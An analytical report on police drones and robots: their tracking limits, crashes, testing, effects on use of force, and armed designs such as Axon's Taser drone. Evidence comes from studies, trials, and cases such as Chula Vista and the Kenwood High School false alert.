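Police know the destination of an ordinary DFR flight before the drone takes off, but in a pursuit the fleeing person chooses the route and may head for tall buildings, bad weather or an airport. Warwick, Rhode Island, has a waiver for its police drone, but DroneXL reports that it lacks approval for the airspace around the local airport, where the FAA's map sets the pre-approved height at zero feet. A driver who fled into that airspace would escape the drone even if its tracking were perfect.

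Buildings can also cut the radio link. A drone that loses contact commonly hovers or flies home, and so stops following the person. If the tracking software runs on the drone, the drone might instead keep following with nobody watching. A department needs to decide beforehand which it wants.

Wind can slow a drone or ground it. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) covers 114 incidents from 2016 to 2021 in which a volunteer rescue team in Boulder County, Colorado, flew drones, sometimes for police. The team bought one model partly because it could fly in sustained winds of up to about 22 miles an hour. During a wildfire in December 2021, gusts of 100 miles an hour grounded all aircraft.

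Drone noise affects what people on the ground do. In one night search that Ray and colleagues describe, the sound of the drone alerted a fugitive and may have helped him escape. In another, people fleeing police stayed in a ditch because they thought the drone could easily see them, and a police dog team found them there. A driver with his windows closed is less likely to hear a drone than someone on foot, so evidence from one kind of pursuit may not apply to the other.

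The Boulder team also found it hard for one person to search the video while flying a drone far away and low over rough ground, so a second person often watched the screen. Its pilots rarely used automatic search patterns, which took a long time to set up and didn't suit mixed terrain. Software has since improved and taken over much of the flying, but the remote pilot still has to notice if the drone switches to the wrong target. That takes the kind of attention to the video for which the Boulder team often used a second person.

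Police drones can also crash. On 28 August 2026 the Boston Police Department (2026) announced a DFR pilot with Motorola Solutions and BRINC to assess drones as "a tool to improve safety for residents and first responders". Six days later, at about 1:30 p.m., one of the drones crashed in a driveway in the city's Brighton neighbourhood. *No, Boston Police Didn't Really Turn Against Big Brother* (Faraone, 2026) reports that the responding officer found it in pieces and wrote that it seemed to have hit a vehicle. DroneXL identifies the drone as a BRINC Responder and the vehicle as a Mazda.

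The city's largest police union said the drone had "destroyed" the car, and called the programme ineffective and invasive. Faraone, who also dislikes the programme, thinks the union really wants more officers and higher pay. He does not say what caused the crash. That matters because a faulty part would call for inspections in every department that flies the model, while a pilot's mistake might call only for better training in Boston.

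In the summer of 2026, a New York police Skydio X10 drone fell near a World Cup fan zone in Brooklyn, and its battery caught fire on the pavement. Nobody was hurt. The police blamed a malfunction, while Skydio said it had found no evidence in the flight logs it had analysed of a safety malfunction that could have caused the incident. In May 2025, another of the department's X10s had caught fire after landing on a precinct roof. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, blamed wear on a battery connector, and the company said it had found a pattern in the flight data that would give early warning of such wear.

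New York's police recorded 2,595 drone operations in the first three months of 2026. If they had flown at that pace since May 2025, the two fires would amount to about one for every 6,000 flights. Axon estimates that 2,900 DFR missions are flown across the country each day, so at that rate a drone would burn or fall about every two days. Two events are far too few to establish a rate, and departments may not publicise small crashes, but the calculation shows why faults that are rare per flight happen regularly as programmes grow.

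A drone that falls from higher up can do more damage. Miami Beach's drones may fly up to 150 feet, according to CJTTEC. A drone falling from that height would hit the ground at somewhat under 67 miles an hour, allowing for air resistance. Parachutes help if they have enough height to open. British police forces have included emergency parachutes and automatic collision avoidance in their trials, according to *Transforming Policing from Above*, an article from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the UK.

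Inspections can catch some faults before take-off. CJTTEC reports that staff may inspect a drone between flights or, for drones kept in docks, rely on camera feeds and sensors. A camera might miss a worn connector. As departments stop posting staff on the roof, they need sensors or scheduled inspections to replace the checks those staff made.

### Who tests what

An FAA waiver concerns air safety, not tracking accuracy. The closest thing to an independent test of police drones in the United States comes from the National Urban Security Technology Laboratory, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The lab's SAVER programme tests equipment that first responders can buy and publishes the results. In September 2026 the lab assessed equipment for stopping other people's drones. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Counter-Drone Tech With State and Local Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes its director,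 Alice Hong, as saying of this equipment that if responders are going to use a technology, "we'll test it under operational conditions".

In November 2024 the lab had eight experienced pilots try five drones in Miami. According to UAS Vision's *NUSTL Publishes Assessment Report on Blue UAS for First Responders*, the pilots scored each drone on 15 criteria in three scenarios, from 1 (met none of their expectations) to 5 (exceeded them). The Skydio X10D scored highest, at 4.0, and was the only one that met all their expectations. Scores like these help a department choose a drone that is easy to fly, but they don't measure how often it would lose a car. Measuring that takes repeated attempts and a count of failures.

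The lab also had 26 public-safety pilots test five drones. According to DroneXL's summary of the trial, three of the five could not fly in Manhattan, and radio links dropped at 50 feet. The drones came from the Defense Department's Blue UAS list, which certifies drones as secure against hacking. A city that buys from the list therefore has some assurance that its data is secure, but the drone may still not work among tall buildings.

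DroneXL adds that the scores of Chinese-made drones remain private. Departments that already fly Chinese drones need those scores to decide whether to replace their drones. International Fire and Safety Journal's *FDNY expands autonomous drone technology for emergency response in New York City* reports that the New York Fire Department spent a week from 30 July 2025 testing Blue UAS drones in Manhattan with the city's police and the same federal lab.

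There are also standard tests, mostly for simpler skills. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, publishes tests in which a pilot flies to set positions and points the camera at marks inside buckets. Agencies can use them to compare pilots and drones on the same course, but the buckets stay still. A NASA presentation on drones in disaster work reports that some agencies use the NIST tests in pilot training and others don't. NIST has also run prize competitions for first-responder drones, which emphasized performance and endurance, according to its *PSCR UAS Program Overview*. For ground robots, the standards body ASTM International publishes tests of skills such as climbing stairs, crossing gaps and keeping a radio link when a wall is in the way.

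The Homeland Security lab has already combined a standard course with realistic scenarios. In November 2019, nine pilots flew four small drones over a NIST course and a mock town at Camp Shelby, a military training site in Mississippi. They searched for a lost hiker, responded to a flood and flew a mission at twilight, according to AviationPros' *First Responders Assess Drones for Search and Rescue Missions*. The drones are now out of date, but the format would suit a pursuit test well if a few cars were added.

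British police have tried drones for tracking suspects. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) worked with the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's airspace regulator, on a model of the risks to other aircraft and to people on the ground. The NPCC reports nearly 54,000 drone deployments in a year, in which police found almost 1,500 high-risk missing people and a similar number of suspects. The figures don't include suspects the drones lost. All 47 forces already send monthly data to a shared system, so adding lost suspects should be fairly easy.

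Nottinghamshire Police took on a 12-week trial of a robot dog, with money from the Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser. Police Oracle's *The robot dog being tested in-force which could enter service by 2026* reports that the force's firearms training team planned to use it in exercises that might include armed sieges, hostage negotiations and building searches, then send its results and recommendations to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The robot could enter service in 2026 if the trial went well. This is a sensible way to test a robot for sieges, but the trainers also give the officers their instructions, so an outside observer should record failures such as a lost link in a stairwell or a person the camera missed.

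### What a test of pursuit would have to contain

A useful test would show how often police end up with the right person, the wrong person or nobody. It would need:

1. Drivers who are trying to escape. Trained drivers on closed streets would use turns, garages and changes of speed, and would earn a bonus for losing the drone. Some runs should use ordinary driving for comparison.
2. Look-alikes. The organisers would put a known number of cars of the same model and colour near the target, from none to five, in moving and queuing traffic.
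3. Measured gaps. Bridges, trees and buildings would hide the car for two, four and eight seconds, sometimes with more than one way out.
4. Darkness and weather. Crews would repeat the runs at night, with colour and thermal cameras, and in wind and rain up to the maker's limits.
5. A change from car to foot. The driver would park and run, sometimes with passengers who scatter in different directions.
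6. Broken links and low batteries. Testers would cut the radio connection without warning and make one drone hand over to another in mid-pursuit.
7. Distracted remote pilots. Some would watch one drone and others two or three, while observers time how long each takes to notice a target switch.
8. People steering by hand. Without these runs, nobody could say whether the software makes more mistakes than a good pilot or fewer.
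9. Drivers' own reports. Each would press a button on first noticing the drone, and the car's GPS would record whether he then sped up. This would supply one of the numbers missing from the comparison of capture and harm.
10. Controlled failures. Over empty ground, the crew would stop a motor or trigger a low-battery landing, to see where the drone comes down and whether its parachute opens in time.

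Test organisers should report, as their main result, the share of runs that end with the machine following the wrong car or person without a warning. They should give separate figures for light and heavy traffic, because an average could hide a very bad result in heavy traffic. They should also report how often the software correctly gave up, so that a cautious system doesn't look worse than a reckless one.

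The test needs many runs. If a drone makes no unnoticed switch in 60 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5 percent, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of clean runs. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take 300 clean runs. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours of flying for one set of conditions, which is more than most police departments could manage, though a federal lab could. Testers could fly less by replaying recorded video through each new version of the software and reserving live runs for the conditions in which it performed poorly.

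The Homeland Security lab would be well suited to organise the test because it already recruits working pilots and doesn't sell drones. It should publish the results for every model it tests, including Chinese ones, and repeat the test after major software updates, which can change how a drone tracks without any change that buyers can see.

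## Does a drone at the scene calm an encounter or inflame it?

A drone can track the right person and still mislead officers about what he is holding. Just over half of Chula Vista's early drone flights were for people causing a disturbance or for psychiatric evaluations, according to the Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020), an entry for a policing award. Few people on these calls are trying to get away. The danger is that officers misread someone and hurt him, or that he hurts them.

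The standard argument that drones calm encounters, made in Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders*, is that an early look lowers the chance of force because officers have longer to choose what to do. In the first year of Chula Vista's programme, drones arrived an average of 3 minutes 39 seconds before patrol cars on emergency calls that both attended, and about seven minutes before them on urgent ones, according to the department's own account in OECD's *Chula Vista Police Drone as a First Responder (DFR)*. Officers can use that time to park around the corner, agree who will do the talking, or wait for a colleague with mental health training. Supervisors can also watch the video and slow things down, which is useful because the officers who arrive first are often the least experienced.

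Distance helps for a similar reason. An officer five yards from a man with a knife may have a second to decide what to do, while a pilot watching through a drone is in no danger. The drone may also show whether a man reported to have a knife actually has one. If it shows that nothing is wrong, the department can choose not to send officers, which removes the chance that they will use force.

All of this depends on the drone sending accurate information, officers receiving it, and the drone not upsetting the person below or bringing police to people they would otherwise have left alone.

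### The lighter outside the taco shop

Police and drone makers often cite a 2019 call in Chula Vista about a man waving a gun outside a taco shop, in which the drone's remote pilot saw him light a cigarette with the object. The award entry includes details that retellings tend to omit. The caller was calm and told the dispatcher that the object might be a lighter, though it was frightening customers. The drone was overhead five minutes before any officer arrived. The pilot zoomed in on a black, pistol-shaped object and described the parking lot and the people in it over the radio. Officers waited nearby, watched the video and asked for other views, and the man never noticed the drone.

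The case shows that the calming mechanism can work. The pilot learned something important, the officers received it in time, and they changed how they approached. But it doesn't show that the drone prevented a shooting. A department official, quoted in The Marshall Project's *It’s a Bird. It’s a Plane. It’s the Police*, imagined officers rushing in and the man turning with the lighter in his hand, and said "we can see how easily that could become a tragedy". Perhaps, but officers also talk to many people holding gun-shaped objects without shooting them. A dispatcher who passed on the caller's doubts might have made the officers more careful without a drone.

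The encounter also ended well partly through luck. If the man had not wanted a cigarette, the pilot would last have reported a black, pistol-shaped object in his hand. That report would have sounded more reliable than the caller's because it came from a fellow officer with a 30x zoom.

The programme's totals don't settle the question either. In its first 19 months, it flew to about 2,500 calls, assisted in 322 arrests (13 percent), and cleared 589 calls (24 percent) without sending a patrol unit. Those cleared calls are an upper limit on the encounters it avoided, because a patrol would have found nobody at some of them. The department's public dashboard counted calls, arrests, avoided dispatches and response times, none of which measures force. In 2019 the department credited the drones with helping officers use "less force". A year later, it wrote more cautiously in an award entry that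 better de-escalation "may be found to result in fewer violent encounters".

Newer programmes publish similar figures. Police in Schenectady, New York, had made 1,529 drone flights by June 2026, of which 497 needed no ground unit and 84 contributed to an arrest, according to Brinc's *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026). The share that needed no ground unit, about a third, is higher than Chula Vista's, but the two cities may send drones to different kinds of calls, and the Schenectady figures come from Brinc, which sells the drones.

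### What a pilot's report does to an officer

The best evidence on how a drone might change an officer's decision to shoot comes from an experiment without drones. Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested 306 working officers in a firearms simulator for *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019). They came from 18 agencies in two states and averaged 11 years on the job, according to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*.

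Each officer held a laser pistol and heard a dispatcher describe a stranger walking around a house and peering in the windows. About a third heard nothing more, another third heard an update that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone. The officers then saw a video of the man facing them with his hands in his jacket. For half the officers, he quickly pulled out a phone and pointed it as if to film them, and for the other half he drew a handgun.

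| Update the officer heard | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Appears to be holding a gun | 62% |
| Appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |

Every officer who saw the handgun fired, whatever update they had received. Each percentage is based on only about 50 officers, so the figures are rough, but the gaps are too wide to be chance. Taylor attributes the gaps to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits what one already believes. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), he argues that officers were not simply protecting themselves, because correct information made them much better at telling a phone from a gun.

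A remote pilot, like a dispatcher, reports to officers from a distance, but the pilot also has a camera. In Taylor's set-up, a pilot who wrongly reported a gun would cause about one extra shooting for every three unarmed men, and one who correctly reported a phone would prevent about four in five of the shootings that would otherwise happen. These figures would be far lower on the street, where a man rarely pulls something suddenly from his jacket towards an officer.

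The same numbers show how good a pilot has to be. Suppose the pilot tells officers that an unarmed man has either a gun or a phone, and wrongly says "gun" in a share *w* of cases. The chance that an officer shoots him is then

0.06 × (1 − *w*) + 0.62 × *w* = 0.06 + 0.56*w*.

This is below the 0.28 for officers who heard no update as long as *w* is below about 0.39. A pilot could therefore be wrong about more than a third of unarmed men and still protect them on average. That is encouraging for the chiefs, but it leaves out armed men. Taylor noticed, but did not measure, that officers who expected a phone fired much later when a gun came out, so a pilot who mistakes a gun for a phone could get an officer killed.

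Nobody knows how often pilots make either mistake, but the resolution of the video gives some idea of the difficulty. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide shows 30 metres of street, a handgun 20 centimetres long is 13 pixels across and a phone about 10. Zooming in until the frame shows three metres makes them 128 and 96 pixels across, which makes them much easier to tell apart, provided the man holds still and his hand isn't covering the object.

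Pilots can't fix this just by hedging. The dispatcher in the experiment said only that the man "appears to be" holding a gun, and most officers still shot him. A pilot who isn't sure may do better to describe the person's behaviour without using the word "gun", though Taylor didn't test that.

Taylor also didn't test a correction. His updates followed a neutral call about a trespasser, whereas a drone often flies to a call because somebody has already reported a gun. A pilot who then reports a phone has to undo the first message, and Taylor writes that people "tend to cling to their initial interpretation" even when they get better information. So a correction probably wouldn't produce the full drop from 62 percent to 6. Officers who see the video themselves might change their minds more readily than officers who only hear about it.

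Evidence from real calls also suggests that officers tend to keep the label a call is first given. Gillooly (2019), a former 911 call-taker, recalls hesitating between "man with gun" and "suspicious person" when a caller hadn't had a good look. "Man with gun" had the highest priority, seven, and sent several units at once with lights and sirens. Gillooly later found that if dispatch had coded a mental health or public assault call as high priority, officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to code it that way too, according to the Council on Criminal Justice (2024). Another simulator study, *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (Forepaugh, 2020), found that the threat in the dispatch message affected officers' decisions more than the suspect's race did.

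### A false alarm at a Maryland high school

An automatic alert can mislead police from the start. In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a student after software mistook what he was holding for a gun. No drone was involved, but the same thing could happen wherever software alerts trigger a police response, including a drone launch.

The software, made by Omnilert, searches school camera footage for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October, the system sent an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School. By 7:06, two school safety managers and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23,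 expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

The student, Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the empty bag.

People had checked the alert twice by then. Omnilert's staff reviewed the image and mistakenly passed it on, and the school's safety staff corrected the mistake within two minutes. But the correction never reached the officers who came 17 minutes later. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education found one likely reason. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture, which can cause a user to miss the text message saying that staff have cancelled the alert. Fifteen people received the original alert, and any of them could have passed it on.

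The inspector general also found that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts sent to the school system required a call to the police. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a second look, so the software wasn't wrong 99 percent of the time. Even so, a drone that checked alerts like these would spend nearly all its time looking at harmless things.

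Suppose that one software alert in 100 involves a real gun, and that a remote pilot recognises 95 percent of guns but mistakes 5 percent of harmless objects for one. Out of 10,000 alerts, the pilot would report 95 real guns and 495 that don't exist, so about five out of six reports of a gun would be wrong. The drone would still be a great improvement if police had been sending armed officers to every alert, because it would spare more than 9,000 people an armed response. But if police had been ignoring nearly all the alerts, it would create hundreds of armed responses. The real error rate may be higher than my invented 5 percent, since a pilot who knows that software has flagged a gun will be looking for one.

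With a higher alert threshold, the software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more guns. A student injured in a 2025 shooting at a Nashville high school is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol before he fired.

A drone might have shown the Kenwood officers four teenagers and a bag of chips, but the school's staff had already interpreted the first picture correctly and failed to pass that on properly. Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county and several officials on 17 November 2026, alleging that officers had forced all four to their knees. *Omnilert Litigation*, from their lawyers at the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers be told when a call started with an AI alert. These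 proposals would suit drone programmes well. A remote pilot's correction should likewise go to everyone who received the original report, and each officer should acknowledge it over the radio.

### Fear of the machine and voices from above

The man outside the taco shop never noticed the drone, so his case can't show how people react to one they notice. Someone in a mental health crisis may already believe that people are watching him, and a hovering camera would confirm it. He might run, and officers might take that as a sign of guilt. Others might calm down because they know the encounter is being recorded.

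Researchers at University College London and the London School of Economics have begun to test whether meeting a police drone makes people trust the police more or less. Heikkilä describes meeting one in their virtual reality experiment in *Police are rolling out new tech without knowing their effects on people*. Virtual reality is a safe way to measure trust, but it probably understates panic, because participants know that no officers are on their way.

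A drone's loudspeaker could calm an encounter or inflame it. A pilot could tell a frightened man that officers are coming and what they will ask him to do, while nobody is close enough to threaten him. But the man can't see who is talking, wind and rotor noise may drown out some of the words, and the pilot may not be able to hear his answer. The risk is probably greatest when officers arrive and start shouting their own orders. If the drone tells him to stay still and an officer tells him to raise his hands, he can't obey both. The pilot could reduce this risk by going silent as soon as an officer on the ground starts talking.

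### Two trials of drones as first responders

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former Salt Lake City police officer, ran what his university calls the world's first randomised controlled trial of drones as first responders. The trial took place in Montgomery County, Maryland, from December 2025 to April 2026. The county's remote pilots send drones to burglaries, assaults, missing persons and other urgent calls.

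*Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*, from the University of South Carolina, reports early results from 652 drone flights. The median drone arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol. Almost half the drones arrived before anyone had dispatched an officer, and when both went, the drone got there first nearly 74 percent of the time. In 19.5 percent of flights, the pilot decided no officer needed to come.

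The university's account does not describe how the trial randomly assigned calls. This matters because, if pilots chose which calls received a drone, comparing those calls with the ones they passed over would mix the drone's effect with the pilots' judgement.

Mourtgos also found that response times improved on calls without a drone, which he takes as a sign that drones relieve patrol officers of work. That may be right, but 19.5 percent of 652 flights is only about 127 calls in five months, less than one a day. Unless drones also shortened many of the calls officers did attend, something else probably contributed to the improvement.

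These findings concern speed and workload. On force, Mourtgos says only that drones may give officers an advantage that lets them use less force, for example by locating an armed robber before officers approach. White, in *DFR in action*, credits the county's drones with a crucial role in de-escalating dangerous encounters, but the early results don't test that. Mourtgos and colleagues have also studied a large urban department, including its use of force, and expected to publish that work in summer 2026.

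The drones' speed could even increase the number of encounters. A man who is shouting at passers-by may be gone after 12 minutes but still there when a drone arrives after five, and the drone can then lead officers to him. The calls that pilots clear from the air are mostly harmless, whereas every added encounter involves a person. Suppose that officers would use force on 0.2 percent of the calls that drones clear and in 1 percent of the encounters that drones add. Both numbers are invented. Clearing 195 of every 1,000 calls would then prevent 0.39 uses of force, and 39 added encounters would cancel that out.

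San Francisco's police planned a trial that could help count such encounters. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026), registered in March before the trial began, describes the plan but has no results. From 18 May to 31 August 2026, drones in one police district would handle lower-priority calls from an approved list. For each eligible call, the pilot would flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone. The department would also compare these calls with similar ones in a second district without drones. The department expected about 2,500 eligible calls a month.

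The trial's main outcomes are how long a call waits, how long it takes to clear, and how it ends. Officer safety is a secondary outcome. The department would estimate injuries avoided, rather than count injuries in the trial, by checking whether drones take over the types of call in which officers tend to get hurt. The listed outcomes do not include use of force, although the department could have compared it across the same two groups of calls with little extra work.

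Assigning calls by coin flip also has a weakness, because a pilot who knows what a call is about can flip again or skip the flip to avoid an inconvenient result. A computer that assigned each call and recorded the assignment would remove that temptation.

### Measuring force

A trial that could settle the question would randomly assign calls to receive a drone or not before any drone takes off, and count uses of force across all the calls, including those no officer attended. Counting force per encounter would be misleading. Suppose officers attend 1,000 calls without drones and use force on 10 of them, or 1 percent. With drones, they skip 200 harmless calls and use force on nine of the remaining 800. Force per encounter has risen to 1.1 percent, even though officers used force on fewer calls.

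Deaths are too rare to be the main measure of a drone's effect. US police shot and killed 986 people in 2015 (Pavlou 2016, *Armed with Technology*), or about one for every 18 police agencies. Departments should also count how often officers point a gun at someone, handcuff someone they then release, use a Taser or physical force, injure anyone, or are injured themselves. Counting pointed guns is especially useful because officers point guns more often than they fire them, and because this is the harm the Kenwood students describe.

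Even these measures require data from many calls. If officers use some kind of force on 1 percent of calls, a trial would need about 4,700 calls with drones and 4,700 without to have a good chance of detecting a drop to half that rate. At Montgomery County's pace, that would take three years of flights. Detecting a one-quarter drop would take about 22,000 calls in each group, so several departments would have to pool their results.

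For each flight, the department should also record what the pilot told officers about weapons and what the person actually had, to show how often pilots wrongly report a gun or miss one. Reviewers could determine what the person had from body camera video, without knowing what the pilot had said. They could also note whether the person seemed to notice the drone and what he did next. For calls that the pilot closed without sending anyone, the department should check whether somebody called again within a day or got hurt.

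Researchers could use Taylor's simulator, without a field trial, to test whether a drone pilot's correction can undo the effect of a false report of a gun. They would tell officers first that a man has a gun and then that he has a phone, giving the correction to one group by radio and to another with drone video. About 50 officers in each group, as in the original experiment, could be enough.

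## Robot dogs, armed robots and force by machines

A drone outside a house can only give officers information. A machine that police send indoors can also open a door, block someone's way or take something from his hand, and a few can hurt him. So far, police have used ground robots mostly to look around.

### What police do with a robot dog

Spot, the Boston Dynamics robot dog, weighs about 75 pounds and needs an arm attachment to open doors and pick things up. By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using it, according to company figures in Kelly's *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (2025). A basic Spot costs about $100,000, but the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 each for two with add-ons. Houston police have three Spots, New York police have two and Las Vegas police have one.

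Los Angeles has published an unusually full record of what a department does with one. LAPD's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025) lists only four deployments between July 2024 and June 2025:

- After a police shooting in September, officers used the robot to search an overgrown yard and several rooms for other suspects. It opened one door, but then the camera on its gripper failed and it couldn't open the next. Officers finished the search with a police dog and found nobody.
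- In December, a man wanted for an assault with a sword barricaded himself in a cluttered apartment. Police thought he might have climbed into the one next door, so they sent the robot there. Its thermal camera picked up possible body heat under a pile of belongings in a closet, and the man came out and gave himself up.
- In February, the robot searched around a shed where police thought an armed man was hiding. He came out holding a pistol, and the operator kept him in view until he ran. Police arrested him later.
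- In March, after officers had arrested a man with a rifle, the robot checked a route through a building full of debris.

Rough ground or clutter would have hindered a tracked robot in these places, which is the main reason to pay for legs. Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, told Kelly that departments must ask whether the extra mobility is worth the cost and complexity. If a $250,000 robot lasts five years and goes out four times a year, each outing costs $12,500, not counting wages. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million when judging safety spending. By that standard, the robot would pay for itself if it saved one life in about a thousand outings, which is plausible for armed standoffs. But a cheaper robot could often do the same job. San Francisco's police used ThrowBots, small camera robots that officers throw into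 a building, 48 times in 2023, according to 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog*.

Police sometimes use Spot to confront a person as well as to find him. In March 2024, a man in Hyannis, Massachusetts, took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. State police sent in a Spot they called Roscoe to corner him. John Ragosa, the trooper who steered it, told Kelly that the man was stunned and seemed to be thinking "What is this dog?" The man shot the robot three times and disabled it. Police Magazine reports that he then fired at a second robot, which ran on tracks, but missed. He surrendered after police filled the house with tear gas.

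The state police said the robot might have spared an officer from a gunfight, according to Fortune (2024). That is believable, since the man was shooting at whatever came near him. But the gas ended the siege, and police might have used it without sending any officer inside. The shot that hit the pool also shows that a robot can draw fire towards people nearby, even when it keeps officers out of danger.

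Portland's regional bomb squad bought its Spot in November 2024 for about $150,000, using a federal grant. Portland Police Bureau's *Area Police Agencies Introduce Advanced 4-Legged Robot* describes it as unarmed and not for patrol. In August 2026, a man in Portland damaged a drone and a robot that police had sent into a home to find him. Officers then sent in a live police dog, which subdued him even after he hit it with a pipe, according to Police1's *Ore. suspect arrested after attacking K-9 with pipe* (2026).

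New York's police tried the robot dog Spot in 2021 and used it in a public housing building, which provoked a backlash from civil liberties advocates (City & State New York, 2023). Critics objected to the cost and the surveillance, and the department suspended the trial. Two years later the police brought the robot back, and a new mayor, Eric Adams, announced that "Digidog is out of the pound" (Matthews, 2023, *Eric Adams hails arrival of robot police dog called ‘creepy’*). The police commissioner promised that the robot would not use facial recognition. EFF's Beryl Lipton told Kelly that she distrusts the affectionate name because "it's not actually a dog. It's another piece of police technology."

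### What a chasing robot would need

New York's robot dog has a top speed of 3.5 miles an hour, according to NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026). Someone running at ten miles an hour would be nearly 600 feet ahead of it after a minute. The Los Angeles operator watching the man at the shed could keep him in sight only until he ran.

Speed is the easiest of these limits to fix. The Chinese company Unitree advertises a four-legged robot that runs at about 13 miles an hour, faster than most people can run for long. A chasing robot would also need to track someone from about two feet off the ground, where parked cars block the view, and stay in radio contact well beyond the scene. A drone overhead could help with both. Battery life is less of a problem, as Ragosa gets about an hour and a half from Spot, compared with 20 to 30 minutes from his force's drones.

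A drone that catches up with someone fleeing on foot can keep watching them until officers arrive. A ground robot would add little by watching, so police would have no good reason to send one unless it could block, hold or hurt the person. A ground robot built for pursuit would therefore almost certainly be built to use force.

Videos of the RT-G, a ball-shaped Chinese police robot made by Logon Technology, spread widely in late 2024. Its maker says it weighs 125 kilograms, rolls at up to 22 miles an hour, and can fire a net or spray tear gas. Police in Wenzhou have patrolled a shopping street with it, but that doesn't test whether it could catch someone fleeing through a crowd, and its captures on video appear to be staged. If it hit a bystander at full speed, it would carry slightly more energy than a cyclist riding at 25 miles an hour.

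### Dallas and San Francisco

American police have already killed someone with a robot. On 7 July 2016, a gunman shot and killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas and then took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, officers fixed about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and detonated the explosive. The police chief, David Brown, said the other options would have put officers in grave danger. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved.

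Dallas had no policy on killing with a robot because nobody had expected to do it, but San Francisco tried to write one in advance. In November 2022 its Board of Supervisors, the city's council, voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill if lives were at imminent risk and no other option would work. The department said it did not plan to put guns on its robots but might send one in with explosives. A week later, after protests, the board reversed the decision and banned the practice while a committee reconsidered it.

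EFF says San Francisco was the first city to ban deadly force by police robots. 48 Hills, a local news site, later wrote that the 2022 vote gave police the right to use robots that can kill, but that was only the first vote, before the ban. The ban doesn't cover robots that carry pepper spray or a Taser, so EFF wants cities to prohibit machines from using any force on people.

### Axon's Taser drone

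Axon told its AI ethics board in 2021 that it planned a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) describe in *Axon’s Project ION* how the board, an outside panel of advisers, spent more than a year considering the idea. The members considered only the use they found most persuasive. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually need to be closer to hit reliably, so they often turn to a gun when someone is armed. A Taser on a drone might let them keep their distance without using a gun.

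The board designed a trial in which a person would decide on every shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor had confirmed that firing it was within policy. Elected officials would have to approve the programme first. The operator would have to be at the scene and, unless it was too dangerous, be able to see both the drone and the suspect directly. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against going ahead, even with these conditions.

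The four who supported a trial in a few cities thought the device could greatly reduce police killings. The eight who opposed it accepted that the device might save lives, but doubted that police would follow the rules. Many departments already have Taser policies, and officers still misuse Tasers. Courts often shield officers from lawsuits, and a product that starts in a few well-run departments may spread to badly run ones.

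Less than three weeks after the vote, and days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools, a use the board had never assessed. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, including Ryan Calo, the law professor who supports police robots only for uses that a department has specified in advance. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the drone had "no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem". They also objected to the live surveillance cameras that would guide it. Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022).

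Axon remained interested in Taser drones after the pause. The following January, its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced partnerships with several drone companies at a company conference, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. That April, the company said on its website that it saw long-term opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads" (The Markup, 2023). Axon has since invested heavily in Skydio, whose chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast in 2026 that it had been misguided to think the company should write policies against arming its drones. He had been asked about the armed forces, and EFF's conclusion that Skydio won't restrict any of its customers goes further than what he said. Still, neither company's own rules now seem dependable enough to prevent police drones from being armed.

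### Pepper spray in school corridors

Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, offers drones to fight school shooters. They are about the size of a pizza and wait in boxes inside a school. When someone presses a panic button, pilots in Austin, Texas, fly them through the corridors. The company's chief executive told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that the drones first sound a siren and order the shooter to drop the gun, then use pepper spray if the person doesn't surrender. They can also fire pepper balls and ram the shooter at high speed, according to Blad (2026). In May 2026 eight schools in Florida and Georgia planned to test the drones with state money. The first, a high school in Deltona, Florida, with 1,700 students, planned to install 39 of them. Campus Security Today's *Schools Test Nonlethal Drones to Counter Active Shooters* (2026) also lists Colorado among the states with pilot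 programmes.

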